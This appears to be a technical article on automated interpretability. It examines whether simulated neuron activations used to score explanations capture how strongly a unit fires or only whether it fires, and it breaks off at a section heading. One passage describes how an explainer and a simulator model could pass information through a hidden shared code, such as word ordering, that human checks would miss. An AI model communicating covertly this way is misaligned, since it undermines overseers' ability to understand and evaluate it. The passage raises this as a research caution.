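# Do simulated neuron activations predict how strongly a neuron fires, or only whether it fires?

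## Units, explanations and predicted activations

In automated interpretability, one language model writes descriptions of the components inside another, and a third model tests those descriptions. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of unlabelled components or more, too many for people to inspect by hand. Usually, the testing model reads the description of one component and predicts how strongly that component will respond to each word in a passage, normally on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then score the description by comparing the predictions with the real responses. A high score may show only that the description identifies which words the component responds to, without accounting for how strongly it responds.

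### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that passes the list through many hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs a single number. In most interpretability work, "neuron" means one of these hidden units, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for the field. A neuron's activation on a token is the number it outputs for that token.

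Neurons are awkward things to describe, because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that re-expresses the first network's internal state as a larger set of units, the features. From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted as many as 131,072 features. If x is the internal state at some token, the activation of feature i there is

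$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

where training sets the weights W_e and the offsets b_d and b_e, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A further set of weights then rebuilds x from the features, and training rewards an accurate rebuild.

Training also adds a penalty that grows with the total activation of the features, which is why an SAE feature is zero on almost every token. When a feature would improve the rebuild only slightly, the penalty outweighs the gain and training pushes the activation to zero. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the learned offset was almost always negative in its features, so the input had to exceed a threshold before a feature activated. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used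 SAEs in which fewer than 60 features were non-zero at a time. One of those SAEs had 131,000 features, so its average feature was active on fewer than one token in 2,000.

"Unit" means either a neuron or a feature. A feature fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. Zero is not a clear cutoff for neurons. Those in GPT-2 use a smooth activation function that gives small positive or negative values on nearly every token, so deciding whether a neuron fires requires choosing a threshold.

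The Alignment Forum post lists a feature's real activations on the 14 tokens of "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99". The activation is about 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and exactly zero on the other eleven tokens. GPT-4 had explained this feature as the dollar sign in financial data. That explanation was too narrow about where the feature fires, and it didn't indicate that the activation would be strongest on the pound sign.

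### Explain, simulate, score

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They used GPT-4 to apply it to GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps.

To explain a neuron, researchers looked for text that activates it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe a run over 50,000 texts that used the 20 with the strongest activations as examples. Strongly activating examples gave better explanations than random ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that GPT-4, the explainer, saw five excerpts. It received them with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on.

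To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 received that description and five to ten new excerpts without their activations, then predicted the activation on every token. In this role GPT-4 is the simulator, and the number that a read-out rule derives from its output probabilities for a token is the predicted value. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They cut text into 64-token fragments and rescaled each feature's real activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before showing them to the explainer. They then had the cheaper GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. They mixed the two kinds because so few tokens of random text would seldom contain a strong activation, except for the most common features. Researchers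 call this mixture a top-and-random set.

Bills and colleagues scored the explanation by computing the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. They also tried replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, which took more compute, but they relied mostly on correlation because it tracked this second score reasonably well. Correlation has stayed the norm. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons, defines its score as this correlation, and so do van der Ben, Roch and colleagues in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for what they call simulation.

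### A worked example

Suppose an SAE feature has the explanation "words for bad weather", and the test text is "Drizzle turned to wind, and a hurricane flooded Tampa". The numbers below are invented, and the real activations have been rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 2 | 3 |
| turned | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 |
| wind | 4 | 5 |
| , | 0 | 0 |
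| and | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| hurricane | 8 | 9 |
| flooded | 0 | 4 |
| Tampa | 0 | 0 |

The feature fires on three tokens. The simulator predicted a value above zero for all three, but it also predicted a value of 4 for "flooded", where the feature does not fire.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of real and predicted values lie along a rising straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for chance. Write a for the real activations, â for the predicted values, and a bar for an average over all tokens:

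$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

For the weather sentence, this comes to 68.6 / √(64.4 × 86.9), or 0.92. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of values, with tied tokens sharing their average rank; here it is 0.85. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen firing token has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sentence has three firing and seven silent tokens, which make 21 pairs. The simulator orders all of them correctly except "Drizzle" and "flooded", so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95.

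These measures differ in what they can detect. If the predicted values of "Drizzle" and "hurricane" are swapped, so that the light rain gets a 9 and the hurricane a 3, Pearson falls to 0.44 and Spearman to 0.75. AUROC does not change, because it only compares firing tokens with silent ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives the standard proof that Pearson stays the same when every predicted value is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. A simulator that predicted 50 for "wind" and 90 for "hurricane" would still score 0.92 if it scaled all its other values to match. A high Pearson score is therefore no evidence that a predicted 4 corresponds to a real 4.

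Real scores are much lower than the invented ones. On 400 neurons from the OpenAI release, Chen finds that GPT-4's published simulations have an average Pearson correlation of 0.160 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.083.

### Three readings of a predicted value

The simulator put "hurricane" at 9, "wind" at 5, "flooded" at 4 and "Drizzle" at 3. These numbers could mean at least three things, and the explanation, "words for bad weather", does little to settle which because it doesn't mention strength. In the Alignment Forum post's illustration, the explanation likewise mentions only legal terminology, but the predicted values are 10 for "lawyer" and 8 for "court". The difference between those values came from the simulator. Some explanations do mention strength. Of the five in Cunningham and colleagues' table, one does, describing a feature for the number 5 that also has "moderate to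 low activation" on personal names and some nouns.

On the yes-or-no reading, the predicted value is useful only for telling whether the unit fires, and the differences between 3, 5 and 9 are noise or artifacts of the simulator. A score of 0.92 does not rule this out, because a prediction with only two values can also correlate highly with the real activations. If every predicted value above zero becomes a "yes" and the rest become a "no", the correlation drops to 0.68. If the cutoff is 5 instead, so that only "wind" and "hurricane" get a "yes", the correlation is 0.91. That cutoff happens to suit this sentence, and a single invented sentence is no evidence about real units. Some researchers treat explanations as yes-or-no claims from the outset. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation as the claim that a neuron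 activates on all and only the strings that fit it, and Paulo and colleagues want an explanation to work as a binary classifier.

On the confidence reading, a higher number means more certainty that the neuron will fire. "Hurricane" gets a 9 because anyone would call it bad weather. "Wind" gets a 5 because wind is often harmless, "flooded" a 4 because a flood is more a result of weather than a kind of weather, and "Drizzle" a 3 because a little rain hardly counts as bad. If this reading is right, the neuron will fire on perhaps four in ten of the tokens with a predicted value of 4, whether weakly or strongly.

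The magnitude reading is the only one that matches what the 0-to-10 scale suggests. On this reading, the predicted values are estimates of how strongly the feature will activate on tokens where it fires, so "hurricane" should score higher than "wind", and "wind" higher than "drizzle", because a hurricane is more violent than wind and wind more violent than drizzle. The 4 on "flooded" is then an error, because it predicts a moderate activation on a token where the feature did not fire.

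The confidence and magnitude readings are hard to pull apart because an average activation is a product of the two quantities:

$$\text{expected activation} = P(\text{fires}) \times \text{average activation when it fires}$$

A 40 per cent chance of firing at 10 and a certainty of firing at 4 both give an expected activation of 4, so a simulator that reports its expectation will give the same number in both cases. Comparing predicted activations with real ones does not necessarily show whether the simulator is tracking confidence or strength. In the weather sentence, the surest token is also the strongest, so a simulator with information only about how well each word fits the description would still put the three tokens that activate the neuron in the right order. Real features can behave this way. Cunningham and colleagues plot one whose high activations fall mostly on apostrophes and whose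 low ones include other punctuation, so the best-fitting token also gets the strongest response. A token that always activates the neuron, but only weakly, would separate the two possibilities. "Drizzle" might be one. A simulator that tracked confidence should give it a high value, while one that tracked strength should give it a low value.

### Why the difference matters

Simulation costs much more than scoring methods that ask for one yes-or-no answer per passage. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two yes-or-no methods, fuzzing and detection, came to $676 and $588. Simulation came to about $3,600 when the simulator handled a whole passage at once, and $18,700 when it went token by token. The whole-passage method needs the model's probabilities for the tokens of its own prompt, which the providers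 of leading closed models did not offer at the time. Using such a model as the simulator therefore meant paying the token-by-token price, which was $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against $6,200 for fuzzing. Most of the saving comes from asking for one answer per passage instead of one per token, so a simulator that gave only a yes or no for every token would not be much cheaper than one that gave graded values. Still, if the predicted values contain no more information than a yes-or-no verdict, the extra money seems to buy little except knowing which token in the passage activated the unit, and fuzzing already tests much of that by marking individual tokens.

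The answer also affects what we can conclude from a high score. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and took this to mean that by GPT-4's judgement those explanations account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. This could mean only that the explanations identify which tokens activate the neuron, or it could be the much stronger claim that they also cover why some tokens activate it more strongly than others. Some later uses of features depend on the stronger claim. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats a feature's activation as a measure of how much the model uses that feature on a given token, and ranks features by their share of the total. An explanation that covers only whether a feature fires does not explain that share, even if it scores well.

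## How a simulator produces a graded number

One language model takes a unit's real activations and produces a one-sentence explanation in English. A second model, the simulator, uses that sentence to predict the activations. The simulator doesn't see the real activations, so its predictions of how strongly the unit fires must be based on the sentence or on some other source.

### Activations become whole numbers

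Raw activations vary widely in scale. In the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, features of the small model Pythia-160M had single-digit activations, while those of Apertus-8B ran into the hundreds and thousands. Researchers therefore convert the activations before giving them to the explainer. They set negative values to zero, divide by the unit's largest activation, multiply by 10 and round to the nearest whole number. If the currency feature's maximum is 5.5, its activations of 5.5, 4.9 and 3.7 become 10, 9 and 7.

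After this step, a 10 means the unit's maximum activation, so a 10 on two different units may stand for very different raw activations. With ordinary rounding, anything below a twentieth of the maximum becomes 0, so the explainer would receive an activation of 0.2 on the currency feature as 0.

Setting negative values to zero loses no information for SAE features, which are never negative, and little for GPT-2's neurons, whose negative values are small. It would lose a lot in newer models. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiplies two quantities, and the product can be a large positive or negative number. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, therefore described each neuron twice, once from the text with its highest activations and once from the text with its lowest. One neuron had its highest activations on passages mentioning the eastern Sierra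 and the East Coast, and its lowest on passages about the Pacific Northwest. Setting negative values to zero would have hidden its response to the Pacific Northwest.

In the original format, the explainer reads a list that pairs each token with its whole-number activation, zeros included. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that this list is four times as long as the plain text and hard for a person to follow.

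### A sentence becomes eleven probabilities

At each token the simulator has to supply a whole number from 0 to 10, and like any language model it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The usual read-out, which Choi and colleagues describe, weights each number by its probability:

$$\hat a = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

If the simulator assigns 0 a probability of 0.1, 3 a probability of 0.2, 5 a probability of 0.4 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the predicted value is 0.6 + 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.7. Predicted values can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 10, although the simulator assigns probabilities to only eleven numbers.

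The token-by-token method collects the probabilities by running the simulator once for every token. The all-at-once method puts the whole passage into one prompt, with a placeholder wherever a number would go, and takes the probabilities at all the placeholders from a single pass. For 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues counted about 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens with the token-by-token method, compared with 105,000 input tokens and 5 output tokens with the all-at-once method. The all-at-once method has a drawback for predicting strength, because its prompt has placeholders where the earlier numbers would be, so the simulator cannot grade a token relative to the value it gave the previous one.

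The simulator must be a model that makes these probabilities available. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 because its interface did not return them, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead.

### What the average hides

Because this read-out is an expected value, it cannot separate a certain 4 from a 40 per cent chance of 10 and a 60 per cent chance of 0. Averaging the 10 and the 0 looks like a blunder, but it is the right thing to do if the aim is a small squared error. Write A for the real activation and c for the guess. Then

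$$E\big[(A-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \big(E[A]-c\big)^2$$

The guess c affects only the second term, which is zero when c equals the expected value. In the 40/60 case, guessing 4 gives an average squared error of 24. Guessing 0 gives 40 and guessing 10 gives 60, even though the activation is always either 0 or 10. This holds only if the probabilities are right. If the unit really fires on one such token in ten, the best guess is 1, and 4 is far too high.

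A graded prediction can therefore be useful even for a unit that always fires at the same strength. Suppose a unit is either silent or at exactly 10, and a text has three equally common kinds of token, on which the unit fires 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. A simulator that predicts the average activation for each kind will output 9, 5 and 1, and its correlation with the real activations will be 0.65. If it can only predict firing or silence, and predicts firing for the first two kinds, the correlation drops to 0.57. The difference arises entirely because the graded values reflect how likely the unit is to fire on each kind of token.

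The eleven probabilities contain more than their average does. Anyone who keeps them can compute the two ingredients separately:

$$\text{confidence} = 1-P(0), \qquad \text{magnitude given firing} = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 1} k\,P(k)}{1-P(0)}$$

The simulator that puts all its probability on 4 gets a confidence of 1 and a magnitude of 4, and the one that divides its probability between 0 and 10 gets 0.4 and 10. This requires nothing extra, but it relies on the simulator expressing uncertainty by dividing its probability in this way. A language model that is unsure whether the unit fires might instead favour 3, 4 and 5, since a middling number is a natural way to give an uncertain answer. The formula would then treat this uncertainty as a confident prediction of moderate strength.

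### Other ways to get a number

The simplest alternative is to have the model write the numbers out, without using probabilities. Van der Ben and colleagues prompt Gemini Flash to return a list in JSON, a plain data format, with decimals allowed: 3.5, 0.0, 8.2, 1.0. This works with any closed model, but it doesn't specify what the number summarises. A model whose prediction is the 40/60 split could reasonably write 0, 4 or 10. The paper also describes its simulation score as token-level, but the prompt printed in its appendix requests one number per text, which could not reflect differences between the tokens inside it.

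Chen uses Jev, a commercial model that generates no text and returns a probability for each of several answer options fixed in advance. The options are a rubric of activation levels described in words, and the predicted value is the average level weighted by these probabilities. This average merges confidence and strength, as averaging over digits does. The rubric's wording adds another risk, because a model of this type could follow an option's name instead of its description, according to work by Sun and colleagues (2026) that Chen cites.

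Choi and colleagues had 458,752 neurons to describe and many candidate descriptions to score for each. Even the all-at-once method was too slow for this, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator. It reads a description and a passage, and at every token it learns to predict the neuron's real activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next word. One training example pairs the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the eight tokens of "Submissions are due September 1st".

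This is the only one of these simulators trained on how strongly large numbers of real neurons fire. If the training penalises inaccurate probabilities in the usual way, the simulator does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. But neurons fire more often in that data than in ordinary text, because 20 of the 25 passages for each neuron came from the text that activated it most. The simulator should therefore overestimate how often neurons fire in ordinary text.

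In the first round of the simulator's training, each passage came with a candidate description picked at random, and many candidates were poor. The five that Choi and colleagues print for one neuron score between 0.01 and 0.86. Training on such pairs favors cautious predictions, since the description is often wrong. In a second round, a fresh simulator trained on the best-scoring candidate for each neuron, which should reduce this caution without removing it. A low predicted value may therefore reflect uncertainty about the whole description and have little to do with the token.

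For vision models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* makes the predicted value a measure of confidence by design. The simulator is SigLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors and compares them. With E_T for the caption's vector and E_I for the image's, the probability that a concept c is present in an image x is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x) + a\,b\big)$$

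where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants a and b come from fitting the probabilities to labelled photographs. When the explanation is a single phrase, this probability is the predicted value (explanations with several weighted concepts add up the weighted probabilities). The paper prefers this to predicting activations directly because people tend to think about whether a concept is present. But the real activation in its experiments is an average over the whole image, which presumably rises as a dog fills more of the frame. The probability that a photograph contains a dog is already close to 1 when the dog is small and clear.

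An example with two tokens shows how much the choice of read-out matters. Token A always activates the unit at 4. Token B activates it at 10 40 per cent of the time and otherwise not at all. Suppose the simulator's predicted probabilities match these frequencies.

| Read-out | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the numbers 0 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Most probable number | 4 | 0 |
| Number written out as JSON | 4 | 0, 4 or 10 |
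| Expected level, with levels numbered 0 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of a match, as in the vision simulator | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Magnitude given firing | 4 | 10 |

Given the same knowledge, A can rank above B, level with it or below it. Only the last row gives how strongly the unit fires when it fires, and none of the simulators described here uses it.

### Where knowledge of strength could come from

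Van der Ben and colleagues tell the simulator that 10 means the feature "would activate very strongly", but this doesn't give it a way to work out the strength. The obvious source is the explanation, but explainer prompts tend to steer explanations away from strength. Their explainer prompt shows the activation strength of every example, then asks for the common pattern in one or two sentences. The examples are the ten strongest in the corpus, so they include no text that activates the feature weakly.

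Paulo and colleagues show the explainer a wider range of activations, with the strength of each activating token listed after the example. Their prompt includes a worked case with three idioms:

| Idiom | Activations listed, in order |
|---|---|
| over the moon | 5, 6, 9 |
| till the cows come home | 5, 5, 8, 8, 8 |
| than meets the eye | 5, 7, 6, 8 |

In the version that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the example answer that the explainer is supposed to imitate says the values are highest for the more common idioms, the first and the third. The numbers barely support this, since the second idiom has the highest average. The answer doesn't mention that the last word of each idiom has the highest value or ties for it. Its final explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", which contains nothing about strength except perhaps the word "common".

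If the explanation doesn't mention strength, the simulator has to rely on general knowledge, such as that a hurricane is more violent than drizzle. When Chen shuffled the explanations as a control, Jev's average correlation over 49 features on natural text fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of an open 8-billion-parameter simulator with the original read-out fell from 0.194 to 0.019. A general sense of which words are striking therefore produces almost no correlation without the right explanation. But the control tests the whole score, so a simulator that used the explanation only to find the firing tokens would show the same drop.

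A simulator could also get graded information in a less desirable way, through a private code shared with the explainer. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* recommends different models for explaining and simulating, because a model might write something that only another copy of itself interprets correctly. For example, an explainer that habitually listed the words that activate the neuron most strongly first could pass on their ranking without any reader noticing. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues looked for hidden messages by checking that people also preferred the high-scoring explanations. That check would catch gibberish, but probably not a habit of ordering words by strength.

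### Does it help to show the explainer the strengths?

If explanations conveyed how strongly a feature fires, hiding the activation values from the explainer should make them worse. Paulo and colleagues tested this on features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and scorer. Both prompts marked the activating tokens, but only one gave their values. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with the values and 0.75 without them, and the median detection score was 0.74 with them and 0.73 without. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both tests. The differences between the prompts are much smaller than the spread between features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86 with the values and from 0.65 to 0.86 without.

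These tests could not have detected whether the explainer learned anything about strength from the values. Suppose the values led it to change its explanation from "idioms" to "idioms, strongest on the last word". In fuzzing, the scorer sees "over the moon" with its tokens marked and answers 1 or 0, and the correct answer is 1 under either explanation. Detection works the same way with whole passages. The test set included weak activations, with ten passages from each tenth of the feature's range, but the correct answer is 1 for the weakest tenth as well as the strongest. A scorer that could rank all hundred passages perfectly would get no credit for it. Zhang and Wang criticize yes-or-no validation in general for not testing whether an explanation can distinguish high activation from low. The gain of 0.01, if it is real, more likely comes from the values helping the explainer work out which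 tokens fire at all.

Lee and colleagues had already made a similar comparison using the simulation score, which can reward predicting strengths correctly. They tested two prompts on neurons from GPT-2 XL. Both prompts put brackets around the highly activating tokens and listed them after the text, but only one included their activation values. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average correlation on randomly chosen neurons was 0.124 without the values and 0.109 with them. The standard errors were at most 0.004, so including the values seems to have lowered the score slightly. With GPT-4, the averages were 0.119 without the values and 0.122 with them, which was not a significant difference.

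This is better evidence than the yes-or-no result, but it is still weak. The prompt gave values only for tokens at or above the 90th percentile, so the explainer could compare very strong activations with strong ones but not with weak ones. The correlation also depends on identifying which tokens the neuron fires on, so a small loss there could have hidden a small improvement in predicting strength. Lee and colleagues suspect that explainers struggle with too much complexity, which would cause such a loss.

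Choi and colleagues left the activation values out of the explainer's input and only put delimiters around tokens whose activations were above a cutoff, because they had found that the explainer struggled with lists pairing tokens with values. The simulator still predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and the descriptions averaged 0.61 on the simulation score, against 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Some information about strength may have entered the descriptions indirectly, since the researchers kept the best-scoring of 25 candidates for each neuron and the score depends on the real activations.

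## How much of the score a yes-or-no prediction can earn

An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, and Paulo and colleagues base an argument against simulation on this sparsity. They reason that a crude predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it expected the feature to fire, and zero everywhere else. They compare features to other quantities that are usually zero, which statisticians often model in two parts, one for whether the value is zero and another for its size when it isn't. If the yes-or-no part accounts for most of the variance, an explanation mostly needs to identify the text that activates the feature, and predicting strengths adds little for the extra compute. Paulo and colleagues don't calculate how much of the variance the yes-or-no part explains, though the calculation is short.

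### The score of a perfect firing prediction

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens. On those tokens its activation a has mean μ and standard deviation κμ, so κ measures how much the strength varies relative to its average. Let b be a prediction that is 1 wherever the feature fires and 0 elsewhere. The argument above used μ instead of 1, which only multiplies b by a constant and leaves the correlation unchanged.

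Pearson correlation is the covariance of a and b divided by the product of their standard deviations. The average of b is p and its variance is p(1−p). The average of a is pμ. The product ab equals a on every token, because a is zero wherever b is, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = p\mu - p\cdot p\mu = p(1-p)\mu$$

The average of a² is p(μ² + κ²μ²), which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = p\mu^2(1+\kappa^2) - p^2\mu^2 = p\mu^2(1-p+\kappa^2)$$

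Dividing, μ cancels:

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\mu}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\mu\sqrt{p\,(1-p+\kappa^2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}}$$

Chen proves a formula of the same form for a rule that predicts 1 on the middle token of every excerpt and 0 on all other tokens, assuming the unit is silent on those other tokens.

The square of r is the share of the variance that the prediction captures. For a feature that fires on 1 per cent of tokens:

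| Relative spread κ | Score of a perfect firing prediction | Share of variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 31% |

The share is above half only when κ² is below 1−p, which for a rare feature means a κ below about 1. Sparsity itself has little effect on the score, and almost none once a feature is already rare. With κ at 1, the score is 0.58 for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, 0.705 for one that fires on 1 per cent, and 0.707 for one that fires on 1 in 10,000. The sparsity argument therefore also needs the premise that a feature fires at roughly the same strength each time.

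Neurons need a more general version, because they are not exactly zero below the firing threshold. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations above and below the threshold, and σ is the standard deviation over all tokens, then

$$r = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

Variation below the threshold raises σ and so lowers the score. (Spearman correlation has a ceiling of its own, because all the silent tokens tie in the real activations.)

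### Saying yes only to strong activations

In the weather sentence, a perfect prediction of whether the neuron fires scores 0.84. Marking only "wind" and "hurricane" as "yes" scores 0.91, even though it misses "Drizzle". Pearson correlation gives the most weight to the largest activations, so missing a weak one lowers the score only slightly, and the tokens still marked "yes" are closer to one another in strength.

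A yes-or-no prediction can score much higher if it is "yes" only for strong activations. Suppose a feature's strengths follow an exponential distribution, in which weak activations are the most common and κ is 1. At p = 0.01, a perfect prediction of whether the feature fires scores 0.71. A prediction that is "yes" only for activations above the feature's average firing strength scores 0.86 and captures 73 per cent of the variance, although it misses nearly two thirds of the tokens on which the feature fires.

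The formula gives the maximum score for predicting whether a neuron fires, but other two-valued predictions can score higher. Predicting "yes" only for strong activations takes some knowledge of strength, but a simulator could do it by accident, because the explainer is often given only a feature's strongest examples and its explanation may not cover the weak ones. Paulo and colleagues found that scorers recognised weakly activating examples less accurately than strong ones, and that the drop was steeper when the explanation came from top examples alone. So a simulation score above that of the perfect firing prediction isn't enough to show that the graded values contain more than a yes or no. The fair comparison is with the best two-valued version of the same predictions.

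### How much do real strengths vary?

In practice p, the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires, is small. The 16,000-feature SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used had between 32 and 73 features active at a time, depending on the layer, so the average feature fired on 0.2 to 0.45 per cent of tokens. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) measured firing rates over 10 million tokens for one layer of a small model, using a close relative of the SAE, and found that no feature with ordinary graded activations fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens. At such low rates p has little effect on the score, which is close to 1/√(1+κ²).

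Nobody seems to have published typical values of κ for features of real language models. The closest substitutes are the assumptions researchers make when they generate artificial features for testing SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give each feature an average firing strength between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation usually around 0.5, so κ is a little over 0.1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) draws strengths from a lognormal distribution with a κ of about 0.25. If real features were like either of these, a perfect firing prediction would score at least 0.97 and Paulo and colleagues would be right. These values are design choices, though, and don't come from measuring individual features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did match the overall size of their artificial activations to a layer of Pythia-160M, but that doesn't determine how much any one feature's strength varies. They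 also scale the strength of many features by that of a broader parent feature, which should raise κ.

There is little evidence on real features. The currency feature's three non-zero activations have a κ of 0.16, but they all come from one line of prices. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes anecdotally that a feature's activations often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. Clusters can make κ large even when the values within each cluster are close together. A feature that fires at 2 half the time and at 10 the other half has a κ of 0.67, which lowers the score of a perfect firing prediction to 0.83.

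κ could be higher still. An SAE feature is a weighted sum that ReLU cuts off at zero. In a simple model where that sum is normally distributed and the feature fires on the top 1 per cent of tokens, most activations lie just above the cutoff, a few are much higher, and κ is 0.92. The yes-or-no score is then 0.73. A feature that detects something definite probably has a clearer gap between firing and silence than in this model, so its κ should be lower. Some SAEs also keep only the largest few dozen values on each token and set the rest to zero, which removes many of the weakest activations and should reduce κ too.

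Across the artificial features and this simple model, a perfect prediction of whether a neuron fires captures between about 54 and 98 per cent of the variance. That is always more than half, but at the low end nearly half of the variance depends on how strongly the neuron fires. Anyone with stored activations for a set of features could compute κ for each in minutes, and it would make sense to report it beside every simulation score.

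### Splitting a score into firing and strength

No real simulator predicts firing perfectly. For an imperfect one, it is possible to split the correlation exactly into a part that comes from separating firing tokens from silent ones and a part that comes from differences within each group. Chen proves this identity for tokens grouped by the passage they belong to, but it holds for any grouping. With firing and silent tokens as the two groups, and a simulator whose predicted values are higher on average where the unit fires,

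$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta + r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}$$

η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from the difference between the two groups' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted values. r_w is the correlation between real and predicted values after subtracting each group's average from the values in that group. For an SAE feature, η equals the score of the perfect firing prediction, √((1−p)/(1−p+κ²)).

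In the weather sentence, η is 0.84 and η̂ is 0.79, so the firing part contributes 0.67 of the total score of 0.92. The within-group part contributes the other 0.25. Swapping the predicted values of "Drizzle" and "hurricane" leaves the firing part at 0.67 but changes the within-group part to −0.23, which is why the score fell to 0.44.

The within-group part depends on more than skill at predicting strength. Among the three firing tokens the predicted values are the real ones plus 1, so they correlate perfectly, yet r_w is only 0.76. The reason is the 4 on "flooded". Real activations don't vary among silent tokens, so any variation in the predicted values there is pure error, and it dilutes whatever the simulator got right about strength. If ρ is the correlation among firing tokens alone, then for an SAE feature

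$$r_w = \rho\,\sqrt{\phi}$$

where φ is the share of the predicted values' within-group variation that lies on firing tokens. A simulator with many false alarms has a small φ, and its score will barely reflect ρ.

### Strength counts for little when firing is wrong

To see how much this matters, let R be the simulator's recall, the share of firing tokens on which it predicts firing, and P its precision, the share of its "yes" tokens on which the unit really fires. Suppose the unit is rare and the tokens that the simulator misses are no weaker than the rest. If it gives every "yes" token the same value, its score is approximately

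$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{RP}{1+\kappa^2}}$$

Now let it grade its "yes" tokens, so that its values correlate at ρ with the real strengths where the unit fires. Suppose it also spreads them only as widely as that skill justifies, and gives false alarms the same range of values as correct predictions. Then

$$r \approx \sqrt{RP}\;\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}}$$

With κ at 1, which leaves plenty of room for strength to matter, the scores are:

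| Recall and precision | Same value for every "yes" | Strengths correlate at 0.5 | Perfect strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| both 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| both 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

At a recall and precision of 0.2, perfect knowledge of strength adds 0.06 to the score. Partial knowledge adds less, because the score depends on the square of ρ. Raising recall and precision from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.21 without any knowledge of strength. GPT-4's average score on Chen's 400 neurons was 0.160. If those neurons behaved like the unit in the table, perfect knowledge of strength would add about 0.05 compared with none, and other differences between simulators or prompts could easily hide that.

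Graded values can also lower the score. If a simulator's values vary as widely as the real strengths but track them poorly, the variation adds noise. At a κ of 1, a simulator with this spread needs a ρ of at least 0.41 to match one that gives every "yes" the same value. A simulator that scores worse than its own yes-or-no version might therefore still have some information about strength.

### The test text moves the ceiling

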